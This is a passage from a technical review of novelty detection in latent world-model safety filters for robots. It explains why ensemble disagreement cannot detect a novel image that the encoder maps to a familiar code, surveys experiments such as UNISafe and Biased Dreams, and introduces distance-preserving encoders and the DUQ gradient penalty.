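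When P and Q differ only a little, the detection rate has an upper limit. The table gives this limit for a false-alarm rate of 5%, and the corresponding upper bound on the AUROC, ½ + TV − TV²/2, which appears in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (2023).

| Total variation distance | Highest possible detection rate | Highest possible AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 0.50 |
| 0.01 | 6% | 0.51 |
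| 0.1 | 15% | 0.595 |
| 0.5 | 55% | 0.875 |
| 0.9 | 95% | 0.995 |

The true maximum can be far below this ceiling, especially when false alarms must be rare. *Closed-Form Noise Calibration Against Membership Inference for Random-Allocation DP-SGD* (2026), a paper on data privacy, gives an example with a total variation bound of 0.10 and a false-positive rate of 0.1%. The ceiling on the detection rate is then 10.1%, but the best possible test for the example's two distributions had a detection rate of only 0.22% to 0.24%.

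Codes can be close in value even when their distributions are far apart. If every familiar code were exactly 0.99 and every novel code exactly 1.015, the total variation distance would be 1, and a threshold between the two values would separate them perfectly. Ordinary variation among blocks hides the difference. Suppose transparent objects appear at the same positions as the blocks, so that each novel code is a familiar code shifted by 0.025. If the familiar codes roughly follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, the total variation distance is about 0.01. No detector that uses only that code can then do better than the second row of the table.

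### How close real encoders come to the limit

Total variation also determines the lowest achievable error when novel and familiar cases are equally common, as Avital, Kontorovich and colleagues (2026) point out in *Total Variation Distance between Product Distributions*. The detector that achieves this error flags a code as novel wherever q exceeds p. Building it requires knowing q, the distribution of novel codes, which a robot's builders don't have in advance.

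In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) approximate such a detector with a linear classifier that they call an oracle. They train it on labelled features from both familiar and novel images, then test it on held-out features. They treat its remaining error as unavoidable for any method that reads those features. On a hard test with classes absent from the training set, the error was over 5%, measured as one minus the AUROC, even with features from the largest version of DINOv2. Nakamura and colleagues used an encoder from the same family on their real robot. The 5% figure may overstate the true limit, because a nonlinear classifier could find differences that a linear one misses.

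An error of 5% is far from complete collapse. For large pretrained encoders, most of the difficulty seems to be that a detector without examples of the novelty has to treat many dimensions of the code alike, although only a few respond to it. When Li and colleagues used the novel images to choose the most informative directions, the AUROC of a common distance-based detector rose by more than ten percentage points on average. Smaller encoders with narrow training can do much worse. Li and colleagues trained a network on photographs of aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs, whose features overlapped heavily with those of cats. The same kind of detector reached an AUROC of 0.537, barely above chance.

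A low AUROC alone doesn't prove that an encoder has merged two kinds of image. The encoder may still give them distinct codes, and the detector may be using a poor scoring function.

### Calibrating the threshold

Conformal prediction is a common way to set the alarm threshold. The engineers compute scores for familiar data held back from training and sort them from smallest to largest. With n scores and a target false-alarm rate α, the threshold is the score at position ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉. For 99 scores and a target of 5%, this is the 95th score.

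If another familiar scene comes from the same source as the other 99, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 ranks. It exceeds the threshold only if it ranks among the top five, so the false-alarm rate is 5%. This holds for any encoder or ensemble, which explains much of the method's appeal.

Calibration also uses no novel scenes, so it gives no bound on how many the filter will detect. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) presents the guarantee as a limit on false positives and notes that how well the method flags outliers depends on the score. Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity Shaping for Latent Modeling*, write that calibration alone "guarantees neither OOD detection nor physical safety".

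Under complete collapse, the codes of novel scenes have the same distribution as familiar codes, so for the same actions their scores are also equally likely to take any of the 100 ranks. Scenes with a glass therefore set off the alarm 5% of the time, just like scenes with a block. Lowering the threshold doesn't help, because a filter that catches 20% of the glasses also stops the arm in 20% of ordinary scenes.

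An alarm from such a filter is no evidence of novelty either. Seo and colleagues, who calibrate their filter's threshold this way, argue that a transition scoring above it can be reliably classified as OOD because such scores are rare on familiar data, but rarity alone doesn't justify that conclusion. If one scene in a hundred is novel and collapse is complete, one alarm in a hundred comes from a novel scene, the same proportion as among all scenes. Even a detector that caught every novel scene at the same false-alarm rate would be right in only about one alarm in six.

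The guaranteed 5% false-alarm rate on familiar data is an average over all the calibration sets that the engineers might have collected, but *Score Combining for Contrastive OOD Detection* (2025) points out that in practice they have only one. With 99 calibration scores, the false-alarm rate of a particular threshold varies around 5% with a standard deviation of about 2 percentage points. The paper proposes a stricter threshold that meets the target with a chosen probability. Yu and colleagues add that the guarantee doesn't automatically carry over to a new policy, because the robot's actions then lead to situations with a different mix of scores.

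### Where the ensemble still works

This argument applies only when the encoder merges a new image with familiar ones, and many new images are not merged. If an encoder gives a strange scene a code far from all the familiar ones, disagreement tends to rise as intended. In their block-tower experiment, Seo and colleagues added a rule that halts the robot if even the fallback action has a disagreement above the threshold. With a recoloured target block, disagreement stayed below the threshold and the robot carried on. With much more heavily altered images, it rose above the threshold and the robot stopped. These cases are illustrations and don't provide a detection rate. Seo and colleagues also state that they assume the robot starts in a familiar situation and no visual distractions appear.

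An unfamiliar action, such as an unusually hard swing at a block, can also raise disagreement when the code is familiar, because D takes the action as an input. Seo and colleagues designed their filter for this case. The action may even carry information that the code has lost. For example, a task policy with its own image encoder might respond to the glass with an unusual action, which the filter would then receive along with an ordinary code.

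However, disagreement can also fail for unfamiliar actions. Yu and colleagues trained a world model on recordings of a simulated car that never hit an obstacle. Near the obstacle, the recordings contained only steering commands that kept the car safe, so the model learned to respond too weakly to steering there. All members of the ensemble could share this error. Disagreement rose on average as they moved the command further from the recorded one, but in some cases it fell over part of the range.

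Their proof of how this happens resembles the Lipschitz argument above, with the command in place of the image. Suppose each unit of change in the command moves the true next code by at least 1 and the predicted code by at most 0.1. Suppose also that the alarm score changes no faster than the predicted code and starts 0.05 below the threshold. If the command changes by 0.5, the score rises by at most 0.05, so there is no alarm. If the prediction was exact before the change, it is now wrong by at least 0.45.

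The ensemble kept 38% of 200 runs safe when used as a filter for a car steered at random. A score based on flow matching, which estimates how typical a predicted transition is, kept 91% safe with the same world model. The code therefore still held information that ensemble disagreement did not capture. Yu and colleagues raised the two safety rates to 44% and 96% by also training the model to respond more strongly to commands. They leave changes in the images to future work.

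Later images can also reveal what the first one did not. A glass that the encoder maps to a block's code may crack when pushed, or slide further than a block would. If it cracks, the shards might get a code unlike anything in the recordings, and disagreement would then rise, but only after the glass had broken. If it only slides too far, its next code is that of a block in a slightly different place, which is familiar, so D remains low. Comparing the predicted code with the one computed from the new image would expose the error, but ensemble disagreement does not include that comparison.

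Collecting more images helps if P and Q differ at all. *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* shows that the total variation distance between sets of independent samples approaches 1 as the sets grow. For the shift of 0.025 in the two-number example, the distance rises from 0.01 for one scene to about 0.10 for 100 independent scenes and 0.79 for 10,000. Successive pictures of one glass are far from independent, so they would help less. If P and Q are identical, the distance stays at zero for any number of independent scenes.

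### Larger and more elaborate ensembles

Adding members makes D less sensitive to each member's random starting weights. As K grows, D approaches a fixed function of z and a, which still has the same value for the glass and the block.

An ensemble still can't detect the merger when its members predict a spread as well as an average, as those of Seo and colleagues do. If two observations have the same code, each member predicts the same average and spread for both, so the Jensen–Rényi divergence, which Seo and colleagues use to measure uncertainty, is also the same. The same is true of the variance, the Kullback–Leibler divergence or any other way of comparing the members' outputs. A better measure can more cleanly separate uncertainty due to ignorance from uncertainty due to chance, but only among situations with different codes.

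Ensembles on shared features also have a problem with codes that the encoder kept apart. *Breaking Diversity Collapse in Spiking Pseudo-Ensembles for Efficient OOD Detection* (2026) examines classification heads on a frozen feature extractor. The heads receive the same features and labels and minimise the same loss, so they can learn similar functions despite different starting weights. Extra heads then add little information. *Covariance Last-Layer Ensembles* (2026) describes a similar loss of disagreement and finds that the quality of the features determines whether such an ensemble improves detection.

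The spiking-network paper adds a training objective that encourages the heads to disagree on inputs outside the clean, familiar data. This can help detect a glass if the encoder gives it a different code from the blocks. If the glass and a block have the same code, any objective that makes the heads disagree about the glass makes them disagree equally about the block, so lifting the block also sets off the alarm.

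More recordings of blocks may make the merger harder to detect. Li and colleagues trained a linear layer on fixed image features and approximated the range of weights consistent with the data. As they added familiar examples, that range narrowed and detection of novel images worsened, approaching that of a single model. They conclude that uncertainty about the right answer is different from novelty of the input. Their experiment used a classifier, but the mechanism applies to any heads on a fixed encoder. With more recordings of blocks, the ensemble members agree more closely about the block's code, and therefore about a glass with the same code.

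### Other quantities that depend on the code

The total variation limit extends to anything calculated from z. If a monitor raises the alarm when some quantity g(z) falls in a certain range, the codes that trigger it form a set B, and the limit covers every such set. Adding random steps doesn't help, because applying the same random rule to the codes from P and from Q cannot increase the total variation distance between them (*A Rate-Distortion Based Secrecy System with Side Information at the Decoders*, 2014).

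The failure classifier ℓ, the safety value V and the fallback policy's choice of action are all quantities of this kind. If the glass has the code of a block that is safe to grip, ℓ and V score the grip as safe and D is low. If the filter intervenes for some other reason, the fallback policy picks the action that would be best for a block. Agreement among these components is not independent evidence about the glass, because they all depend on the same code. Li and colleagues similarly point out that, in classifiers, combining a score based on features with one based on outputs doesn't help when the features coincide, because the outputs are a function of the features.

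Density models estimate how common a code is in the training data and treat rare codes as novel. A merged glass has a common code, so its estimated density is high. In *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty*, Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues (2021) fitted Gaussian densities to the features of networks trained on handwritten digits, then showed the networks pictures of clothing. The densities of digits and clothing overlapped for two ordinary networks, LeNet and VGG-16, but not for a residual network trained with a constraint that preserves distances between inputs.

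A Gaussian process on top of the encoder has the same weakness, because it compares features rather than images. In 2021, van Amersfoort and colleagues trained such a model on two interleaved crescents of points in a plane, using an unconstrained network to compute the features. The model's predictions were highly confident even far from both crescents, where there was no training data.

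## Tests of ensemble disagreement in latent world models

If an encoder gives a new image the same code as a familiar one, ensemble disagreement can't detect that the image is new, however many members the ensemble has. The proof doesn't establish how often this happens in practice. Researchers have measured disagreement in several latent world models, and what their results show depends on what they made unfamiliar. An unfamiliar image tests both the encoder and the ensemble. An unfamiliar action, or a code predicted many steps ahead, tests the learned dynamics, which can be wrong even when the encoder is perfect.

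### Disagreement as a reward for exploration

The ensembles in latent safety filters derive from Plan2Explore, the exploration method that Sekar and colleagues published in 2020. Their agent earned a reward for disagreement among the ensemble's predictions, and the world model trained on the images the agent collected. They judged the method by how well the agent could later perform tasks it had not been rewarded for while exploring. An agent can pass this test even if disagreement is low for many novel scenes, because it only has to find enough of them to learn from.

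The encoder also keeps learning during exploration, so two observations mapped to the same latent state need not stay merged, though they may for a long time. If the encoder gives an unexplored room the same code as a familiar one, the ensemble's disagreement is low there and the agent gets little reward for entering. It may therefore never collect the images from which the encoder could learn to tell the rooms apart.

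In *Perceiving the Knowledge Boundary*, Liu, Peng and colleagues use disagreement both as a reward for exploring and as a check on imagined rollouts. They train small networks alongside DreamerV3 to predict the encoder's output for the next image. A predicted state counts as risky if the networks' disagreement about it is well above the running average for that step of the rollout. The agent's policy does not learn from rollouts with too many risky states.

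In a simulated highway-driving task, this agent's average reward after 100,000 training steps was 476, compared with 375 for the standard DreamerV3. The car drove 28% further (502 metres instead of 391), but the total intensity of its crashes was 25% higher, so crash intensity per metre hardly changed. These figures measure the combined effect of exploration and filtering on driving, not whether disagreement would rise for a kind of image the encoder had never received.

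### Disagreement in a safety filter

A safety filter that fails to detect a single novel scene can allow an accident. Seo and colleagues tested their filter, UNISafe, on a simulated car, a simulated robot arm and a real robot arm.

The car drives at a constant speed and can only steer left, steer right or go straight. In one experiment, it had to stay out of a strip along each of two sides of the map, and none of the 1,000 recorded drives entered either strip. The car's equations of motion are simple enough that the researchers could compute which states are truly safe and check the filter's classification of each one. They also tried other novelty scores in place of their own measure of disagreement, calibrating every score on the same held-out recordings.

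| Novelty score | Safe states classified as safe | Unsafe states classified as unsafe | Test drives that stayed safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Density of the code z alone | 0.99 | 0.56 | 0.64 |
| Density of the code and action (z, a) | 0.98 | 0.87 | 0.77 |
| Largest spread predicted by any ensemble member | 0.78 | 0.88 | 0.79 |
| Variance of the members' average predictions | 0.88 | 0.97 | 0.94 |
| UNISafe's ensemble disagreement | 0.93 | 0.95 | 0.97 |

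Seo and colleagues use "true-negative rate" for the share of unsafe states classified as unsafe. One sentence in their appendix describes the errors of the density model on z as false alarms on safe states, which would be the opposite of the errors in the table, where unsafe states are classified as safe. When they raised the threshold for disagreement, so that fewer situations counted as novel, the true-negative rate fell from 0.95 to 0.43, which supports the reading in the table.

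The density of z alone therefore missed 44% of the unsafe states. The dynamics model is probably the main cause, although the result resembles feature collapse. The filter learns from rollouts that start at recorded positions. When an action would take the car into a forbidden strip, the dynamics model tends to predict a familiar code instead, as it did for the car that jumped to safety. A density model that receives only the predicted code cannot detect anything unusual. Disagreement, however, is computed from the code and the action before the jump, and that combination is new.

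The encoder plays some part in this experiment, because the filter presumably needs an image of the car inside a forbidden strip to classify that state, and the recordings contain no such image. But only the car's position is new in that image. Position varies throughout the recordings and every prediction depends on it, so the encoder is much less likely to discard it than to discard the transparency of a glass.

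Another experiment with the car shows when disagreement is useful. The car had to avoid a round obstacle in the middle of the map. The recordings consisted of 1,000 careful drives and a varying number of random ones, some of which hit the obstacle. The table gives balanced accuracy, which is the average of two shares: the share of safe states that a filter classifies correctly and the share of unsafe states that it classifies correctly.

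| Random drives in the recordings | Filter without disagreement | UNISafe |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.84 |
| 10 | 0.79 | 0.93 |
| 50 | 0.84 | 0.93 |
| 100 | 0.75 | 0.92 |
| 500 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| 1,000 | 0.97 | 0.97 |

Disagreement made up for missing recordings of failure and added nothing once there were enough of those recordings. It also helped mainly in difficult situations. With 50 random drives, Seo and colleagues tested 181 safe starting states in which the car pointed at the obstacle. Starting from these states, the filter without disagreement kept the car safe in 63% of cases and UNISafe in 82%. Across all of the roughly 10,000 safe starting states, the figures were 98% and 97%.

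Seo and colleagues also used the car's true position, which a real robot would not have, to switch off the novelty penalty outside the map. Driving off the edge of the map is harmless but unfamiliar, so the penalty would have made the filter too cautious there.

The simulated arm had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three and leave the top block resting on the bottom one. Seo and colleagues trained the world model on 3,000 safe and unsafe attempts recorded by two cameras. They then ran each filter from 1,000 random starting positions.

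| Filter | Failed | Succeeded safely | Ran out of time | Actions overridden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41% | 58% | 1% | 0% |
| Latent filter without disagreement | 30% | 68% | 1% | 7% |
| Latent filter with plain ensemble variance | 18% | 54% | 28% | 51% |
| UNISafe | 20% | 72% | 8% | 38% |

UNISafe reduced failures by a third compared with the filter without disagreement, but it overrode the task policy about five times as often. The share of safe successes rose by only four percentage points, because some attempts that would have failed ran out of time instead. Failures were slightly rarer with plain variance than with UNISafe, but the arm left more than a quarter of the trials unfinished. This fits the argument that plain variance does not separate ignorance from chance, so a filter that uses it blocks familiar actions whose outcomes vary.

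A harder version of the task varied the size, weight and friction of the blocks. With the same task policy, failures fell from 49% under the ordinary latent filter to 22% under UNISafe. A camera can record a block's size but not its weight or friction. The results don't separate the three, so they are weak evidence about the encoder.

On the real arm, the task was to pull a block from a Jenga tower. Seo and colleagues replayed 50 recorded action sequences that had knocked the tower over, using each filter in turn. The replays ended in failure 82% of the time with the ordinary filter and 8% with UNISafe. Apart from small shifts in the blocks, the tower was arranged as in the 720 training recordings, so the danger came from the actions. Like the simulated block experiment, these replays therefore mainly test the dynamics.

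### Altered images of the Jenga tower

The Jenga robot was also tested on altered scenes, although Seo and colleagues assume no visual distractions. It continued when the target block was recoloured but halted when the images were strongly altered, where ensemble disagreement was too high even for the fallback action.

The halts are evidence against total collapse. The fallback policy chooses its action from the code. If an altered scene had the same code and memory as a familiar one, the policy would choose the same action, and the ensemble's disagreement about that action would also be the same. That disagreement is usually below the threshold in familiar scenes, so the encoder must have preserved at least some of the alteration.

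The result for the recoloured block is harder to interpret. Seo and colleagues attribute its low disagreement to a dynamics model that remains reliable for the new colour, but an encoder that discards colour would also produce low disagreement. Paint hardly affects how a block moves, so it doesn't matter here which explanation is right. But a block with a greasy surface might also look slightly different and score low, and the distinction would matter then because the block would slip out of the gripper.

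A few halts can't establish a detection rate either. A filter that misses 45% of novel scenes would still stop the robot in all five of five randomly chosen ones one time in twenty. The scenes in the demonstration were not a random sample, and those that caused a halt looked very different from the recordings. A subtle change that affects the outcome would be a harder test.

### Attraction inside imagined rollouts

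Even if the encoder gives an unfamiliar scene an unfamiliar code, the dynamics model can later turn that code into a familiar one. In *Biased Dreams*, Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026) found evidence of this in four simulated control tasks: swinging up a pole on a cart, and moving a simplified cheetah, a one-legged hopper or a two-legged walker. They trained each world model five times with different random seeds and tested both Gaussian and categorical codes.

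Each model had a separate ensemble of five networks that predicted its next latent state. Berger and colleagues selected ten familiar and ten unfamiliar starting states per training run and generated ten imagined rollouts of 50 steps from each. To measure the true error, they trained a decoder to compute the body's positions from the latent state. They then ran the same actions in the simulator and compared the resulting positions with the decoded ones.

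From the unfamiliar states, disagreement started high but soon fell to the level seen from the familiar states, where it stayed low throughout. Meanwhile, the error in the body's position grew in both cases. The pattern was similar for both kinds of code.

Berger and colleagues attribute it to attraction, in which the dynamics model draws unusual codes towards regions with plenty of training data, where the ensemble members agree. On their two-dimensional map of the codes, a rollout from an unfamiliar state joins the paths that familiar rollouts usually take. For comparison, they used an ensemble that predicts a cheetah's physical state without images. After an unfamiliar start, its predictions became unstable and its members disagreed strongly. They describe these maps as observations, not definitive findings.

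An invented example shows how disagreement can fall while the error rises. A code starts 10 units from the nearest familiar code, and the dynamics model moves it 30% closer at each step. Disagreement is proportional to this distance, and the real scene stays as unusual as it was at the start.

| Step | Distance from familiar codes | Disagreement, as a share of its starting value | Prediction error |
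|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.0 | 100% | 0.0 |
| 5 | 1.7 | 17% | 8.3 |
| 10 | 0.3 | 3% | 9.7 |

Feature collapse happens in the encoder, which gives a novel image a familiar code, so disagreement is low from the first step. Attraction is a different fault, in which the first code is unusual but the difference disappears as the dynamics model predicts further ahead. If the glass on the robot arm's table has its own code, but the model predicts the code of a block after ten imagined steps, the encoder did not cause the error.

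New images can correct attraction, because each one replaces the predicted code with an encoded one, but they can't correct collapse while the encoder continues to give the scene a familiar code. In one version of their test, Berger and colleagues gave the encoder the real image at every step. The position error from unfamiliar states was high at first and then fell as images came in, while the error from familiar states stayed low.

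The harm attraction does to a safety filter depends on where the error begins. UNISafe scores a rollout by its worst moment, so a rollout whose disagreement exceeds the limit at the first step stays flagged even if disagreement later falls. The rollouts from familiar states are more worrying because their errors accumulated without any period of high disagreement, and a filter that relied on disagreement to detect such errors would not intervene.

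Attraction can also make predictions too optimistic. In the same four tasks, the imagined rollouts systematically overestimated the reward, whereas predictions based on fresh images were accurate. Berger and colleagues suggest that the well-covered regions coincide with successful behaviour because the agents had become good at their tasks. Recordings for a safety filter often consist mostly of safe behaviour, so attraction could raise V in the same way. In the experiment by Seo and colleagues, the car that jumped out of the forbidden region behaved like this, though their paper does not test attraction directly.

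Berger and colleagues' choice of starting states limits what the study can show about the encoder. They selected the states with the highest disagreement as unfamiliar, so disagreement was bound to start high. A new observation with low disagreement, such as a glass that the encoder maps onto a familiar state, could not enter the unfamiliar group and might even have entered the familiar one. Some of the selected states came from imagined rollouts that had received no new images, and all of them came from the tasks on which the models had trained, with no new objects or backgrounds.

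Selecting the highest scores also accounts for some of the fall. The ten highest of about 100,000 scores were probably high partly by chance, and would tend to be lower at the next step even without attraction. Chance is unlikely to explain all of the fall, because the position error was also high in these states. A test that chose unfamiliar states by some other measure would give a clearer estimate of how quickly disagreement fades.

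### Ranking errors behind a shared encoder

Vakalis (2026), in *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models*, tested five PreJEPA predictors that shared a frozen DINOv2 encoder and differed in their random seeds. A latent safety filter has a similar arrangement, with separate ensemble members and a shared encoder.

The task was again to control the simulated cheetah. Vakalis used a rank correlation to measure whether the predictors disagreed most where they were most wrong. The correlation is 1 if ranking situations by disagreement gives the same order as ranking them by error, and 0 if the two orders are unrelated. In situations produced by a trained task policy, the correlation was 0.678 (95% interval 0.635 to 0.719). In situations produced by random actions, it was 0.027 (95% interval −0.029 to 0.080, which includes zero).

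A further experiment varied the starting situation and the subsequent actions separately. The ranking became less reliable as either departed from the policy's usual behaviour, so disagreement was less informative in the unfamiliar cases where it was most needed.

An alarm based on disagreement could still work despite a correlation near zero, because Vakalis calculated the correlation separately for each source of data. Disagreement could be high in nearly all the random situations without being higher where the errors are larger. A filter with a fixed threshold would then stop the robot in most of them, which might be the right response. But the result rules out using the size of the disagreement to decide which of two unfamiliar actions is safer in this model.

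A larger problem for judging the encoder is that Vakalis measured error by comparing the predicted features with those the encoder computed from the real future image. If the encoder gives a glass the same features as a block, and the glass slides as a block would, the ensemble members agree and the measured error is small. The case then counts in favour of disagreement. Even if the glass cracks, the measured error rises only if the crack changes the encoder's features. The correlation therefore tests the dynamics only as the encoder represents them, and both disagreement and measured error can stay low when features collapse.

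Vakalis also tried adding a measure of how far a situation's features lay from the training data. For the five predictors, an equal mixture of this distance and disagreement ranked errors slightly better than disagreement alone, raising the correlation by 0.024. Vakalis then applied the same mixture, unadjusted, to two other kinds of world model.

| World model | Disagreement alone | Equal mixture | Distance alone |
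|---|---|---|---|
| TD-MPC2 | 0.776 | 0.756 | 0.521 |
| LeWorldModel | 0.417 | 0.388 | 0.140 |

The mixture was slightly worse than disagreement alone in both. This result covers only one formula on one task, so another correction might still transfer. But it shows that an improvement found on one world model needs testing again before anyone relies on it in another.

### Separating the encoder from the dynamics

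Another part of the study separates the two components more directly. It asks whether the codes contain a quantity that matters to the task, such as the speed of the cheetah's torso, and then whether the model predicts how actions change it. Vakalis did this in three steps:

1. Train a simple linear readout to compute the quantity from the codes of real images, and test it on situations it has not been trained on.
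2. Change the action in the simulator and check whether the readout can detect the real effect five steps later.
3. Let the world model imagine the same five steps and compare the predicted effect with the real one.

The scores below are R² values, where 1 means perfect predictions. For effects, a model that predicts that the action changes nothing would score 0, and a negative score is worse than that.

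| World model and task | Quantity in the current code | Real effect of the action | Predicted effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeWorldModel, running cheetah | 0.58 to 0.61 | 0.13 to 0.20 | −6.33 to −3.36 |
| PreJEPA, running cheetah | Passed the test | About 0.39 | −0.005 to 0.064 |
| LeWorldModel, spinning an object with a finger | 0.54 to 0.56 | 0.73 to 0.79 | −0.87, 0.29 and 0.37 |

In all three cases, the codes of real images contained information about the quantity, but the imagined steps predicted its changes poorly. In LeWorldModel's cheetah results, the overall predicted change in the features pointed in nearly the same direction as the real change, but the part corresponding to speed was nearly at right angles to the real effect and about twice as large. Vakalis concludes that this is not feature collapse, because the encoder had kept the speed and the fault arose in the prediction.

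These measurements used images from familiar tasks, so they don't show what the encoder would do with a new object. One result is weak evidence that the encoder loses information on less familiar data. For three TD-MPC2 models, a readout recovered the speed in situations produced by a trained policy but failed in situations produced by random actions. However, the readout was trained on other data and may not have transferred, so its failure doesn't show that the code had lost the speed.

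The third Dreamer may also lose information when it samples the code from the encoder's probabilities. Vakalis tested four checkpoints with linear readouts, which recovered the task information at every checkpoint from the logits, the numbers from which the model calculates the probabilities. They did not reliably recover it from the sampled code, the memory or the two together, and using up to 1,024 samples did not close the gap.

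This matters because the ensemble in UNISafe receives the memory and a sampled code. If the glass changed the encoder's probabilities only slightly, a single sampled code might well be the same as for a block. A monitor that used the probabilities could then detect a difference that the ensemble could not. The experiment doesn't quite show this, since it used familiar images and linear readouts, and a more flexible readout might recover more from the samples.

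Vakalis also looked for attraction in the PreJEPA predictors, which have neither Dreamer's recurrent design nor its sampled codes. Predictions for different actions were closer together than the encoded real outcomes, and they moved towards the training data, but the results did not meet all the criteria for attraction that Vakalis had set in advance. The effect that Berger and colleagues describe may therefore extend beyond Dreamer-type models, but the evidence is incomplete.

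### Disagreement without an encoder

Some of the weakness of ensemble disagreement remains even without an encoder. *OOD-RL-Bench* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026) compared eight detectors on a simulated moon lander. The detectors received the lander's state directly as eight numbers: its position and velocity in two dimensions, tilt, rate of rotation and whether each leg touched the ground.

They fitted the detectors to 30 normal flights, then introduced nine kinds of fault, with 20 flights for each. The faults included noisy sensors, a stuck control and changes in how the lander moved. To calculate the AUROC, they compared the scores after a fault began with the scores at the same moments of a normal flight.

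Ensemble disagreement had an average AUROC of 0.720. Another detector sampled predictions of the next state from an ensemble and measured the distance between the closest prediction and the actual next state. Its average AUROC was 0.874, the highest of the eight detectors.

The difference arises because disagreement depends only on the state and action before the outcome. If a fault makes the lander respond more strongly to its engines, it may still be at a familiar height and speed. The ensemble members' predictions then still match each other, but they are wrong. Comparing the prediction with the next state reveals the mistake, but only after the lander has acted. A safety filter needs a warning before the arm closes its gripper on the glass, so prediction error cannot replace disagreement.

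One of the faults resembles feature collapse. It replaces the current reading with one from up to ten steps earlier. Every old reading is an ordinary state, so a detector that only checks whether the state is common cannot detect the fault. Similarly, when the encoder gives a glass the code of a block, the ensemble receives an ordinary block. Mittag and colleagues report that delayed readings remained difficult to detect. They may still be easier to detect than the glass, because the lander appears to jump back along its path when the delay begins. The glass causes no jump if it is encoded as a block from the first image onward.

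The averages weight the nine faults equally, so a different mix of faults could change the order of the detectors. Mittag and colleagues present the experiment as a demonstration of their benchmark with one trained policy. The gap between 0.720 and a perfect score shows only that disagreement would still be an imperfect detector if the true state replaced the encoder, not how far it falls short without an encoder in general.

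### Images that look new but have familiar codes

None of these studies tests an ensemble on images chosen because they look new but have familiar codes. Seo and colleagues changed the tower's appearance but did not report how far the codes of the altered scenes were from familiar ones. The other experiments keep appearance mostly unchanged, start from codes that already cause disagreement, or use no images.

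The builders of the arm at the table could run the missing test. They would photograph the arm with many objects absent from the recordings, such as glasses, sponges and greasy blocks, and measure the distance from each photograph's code to the nearest code in the recordings. An object would belong in the merged group if that distance is no larger than the usual distance between two pictures of the same block. A comparison group would contain objects that people judge equally unfamiliar but whose codes lie further from those in the recordings.

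The same ensemble would then score the same actions for both groups, since an unusual action can raise disagreement by itself. If the model has a memory, each trial would also have to start with the same past images and actions, so that only the new object could change the score.

The proof covers only exact mergers, so the experiment would measure how many new objects fall into the merged group and how far apart two codes must be before disagreement rises. The builders would also have to carry out the actions and record what happens, because merging a sponge with a block is a problem only if it makes the arm handle the sponge wrongly.

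## Encoders that preserve distances between inputs

If an encoder maps images of a glass and a block to the same code, no ensemble, density model or classifier that receives only the code can tell them apart. The most direct remedy is an encoder that keeps the codes of different images apart. Researchers have developed such encoders mainly for image classifiers, together with output layers that turn the distance between codes into an uncertainty score.

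### The bi-Lipschitz condition

An encoder E is bi-Lipschitz if there are two positive constants, L₁ and L₂, such that for every pair of observations o and o′

L₁ · d(o, o′) ≤ ‖E(o) − E(o′)‖ ≤ L₂ · d(o, o′)

Here d is a distance between observations, such as the distance between their pixel values. The lower bound prevents collapse because it requires observations that are far apart to have codes that are far apart. The upper bound keeps camera noise from changing the code much, but it cannot prevent collapse by itself, since an encoder that gives every image the same code satisfies it.

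The two-number images from earlier, with position x₁ and transparency x₂, show what the lower bound does. Take a block at (1, 0), another block at (4, 0) and a glass at (1, 4), and let L₁ = 0.5 and L₂ = 2.

| Pair | Distance between inputs | Distance between codes, z = x₁ | Distance between codes, z = (x₁, x₂/2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block and other block | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Block and glass | 4 | 0 | 2 |
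| Other block and glass | 5 | 3 | 3.6 |

The encoder z = x₁ gives the first block and the glass the same code, although their inputs are further apart than those of the two blocks. The lower bound requires their codes to be at least 0.5 × 4 = 2 apart, which the encoder z = (x₁, x₂/2) just meets. An encoder z = (x₁, 100x₂) would break the upper bound. An error of 0.01 in a block's measured transparency would change its code as much as moving the block by one unit.

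The ratio of the two constants affects how easily a detector can use the preserved distance. Suppose two ordinary pictures of the same block differ by up to n, and the picture of the glass differs from every recorded picture by at least D. The codes of the two ordinary pictures can then be up to L₂n apart, and the code of the glass is at least L₁D from every recorded code. The glass is certain to stand out only if L₁D is greater than L₂n. With the constants above, its picture must differ from every recorded picture by more than four times the largest difference between two ordinary pictures of the same block.

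Accurate prediction can also require codes to be a minimum distance apart, not merely distinct. *Toward Adversarially Robust World Models* (2026) considers a dynamics model that stretches distances between codes by at most a factor L and whose predictions land within m of the true next codes. If the true next codes of two situations are a distance u apart, their current codes must be at least (u − 2m)/L apart. For example, if the codes of a lifted block and a cracked glass are 1.0 apart, with m = 0.1 and L = 2, the codes before the grip must be at least 0.4 apart.

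### The gradient penalty

The distance-based classifier that van Amersfoort and colleagues published in 2020 is called Deterministic Uncertainty Quantification, or DUQ. Its training encourages sensitivity to the input as follows:

1. A network f computes a feature vector from the image x.
2. For each class c, a learned matrix W_c transforms the features into a vector of n numbers. The classifier compares this with the class centroid e_c, a running average of the same vector over training images of that class.
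3. The comparison gives a kernel value, K_c = exp(−‖W_c f(x) − e_c‖² / (2nσ²)). It is 1 at the centroid and falls towards 0 with distance, at a rate set by the length scale σ.
4. The classification loss pushes K_c towards 1 for the correct class and towards 0 for the others.
5. Training also computes the gradient of the sum of all kernel values with respect to the pixels, which measures how quickly the sum changes as the image changes.
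6. The loss includes the penalty λ(‖∇ₓ Σ_c K_c‖² − 1)², which is zero only when the gradient has length 1.

The penalty is two-sided, discouraging both flat and steep responses. Van Amersfoort and colleagues also tried a one-sided version that penalised only steep responses. On the two crescents of points, the model trained with it remained confident in regions far from the training data.

To reduce the penalty, training has to differentiate the gradient with respect to the network's weights. This raised the time for one training pass through CIFAR-10 from 27 to 103 seconds, close to the 105 seconds needed for an ensemble of five ordinary classifiers. Once trained, the classifier doesn't compute the penalty, and it ran about four times as fast as the ensemble. Accuracy on familiar images fell from 94.2% to 93.2% with the penalty.

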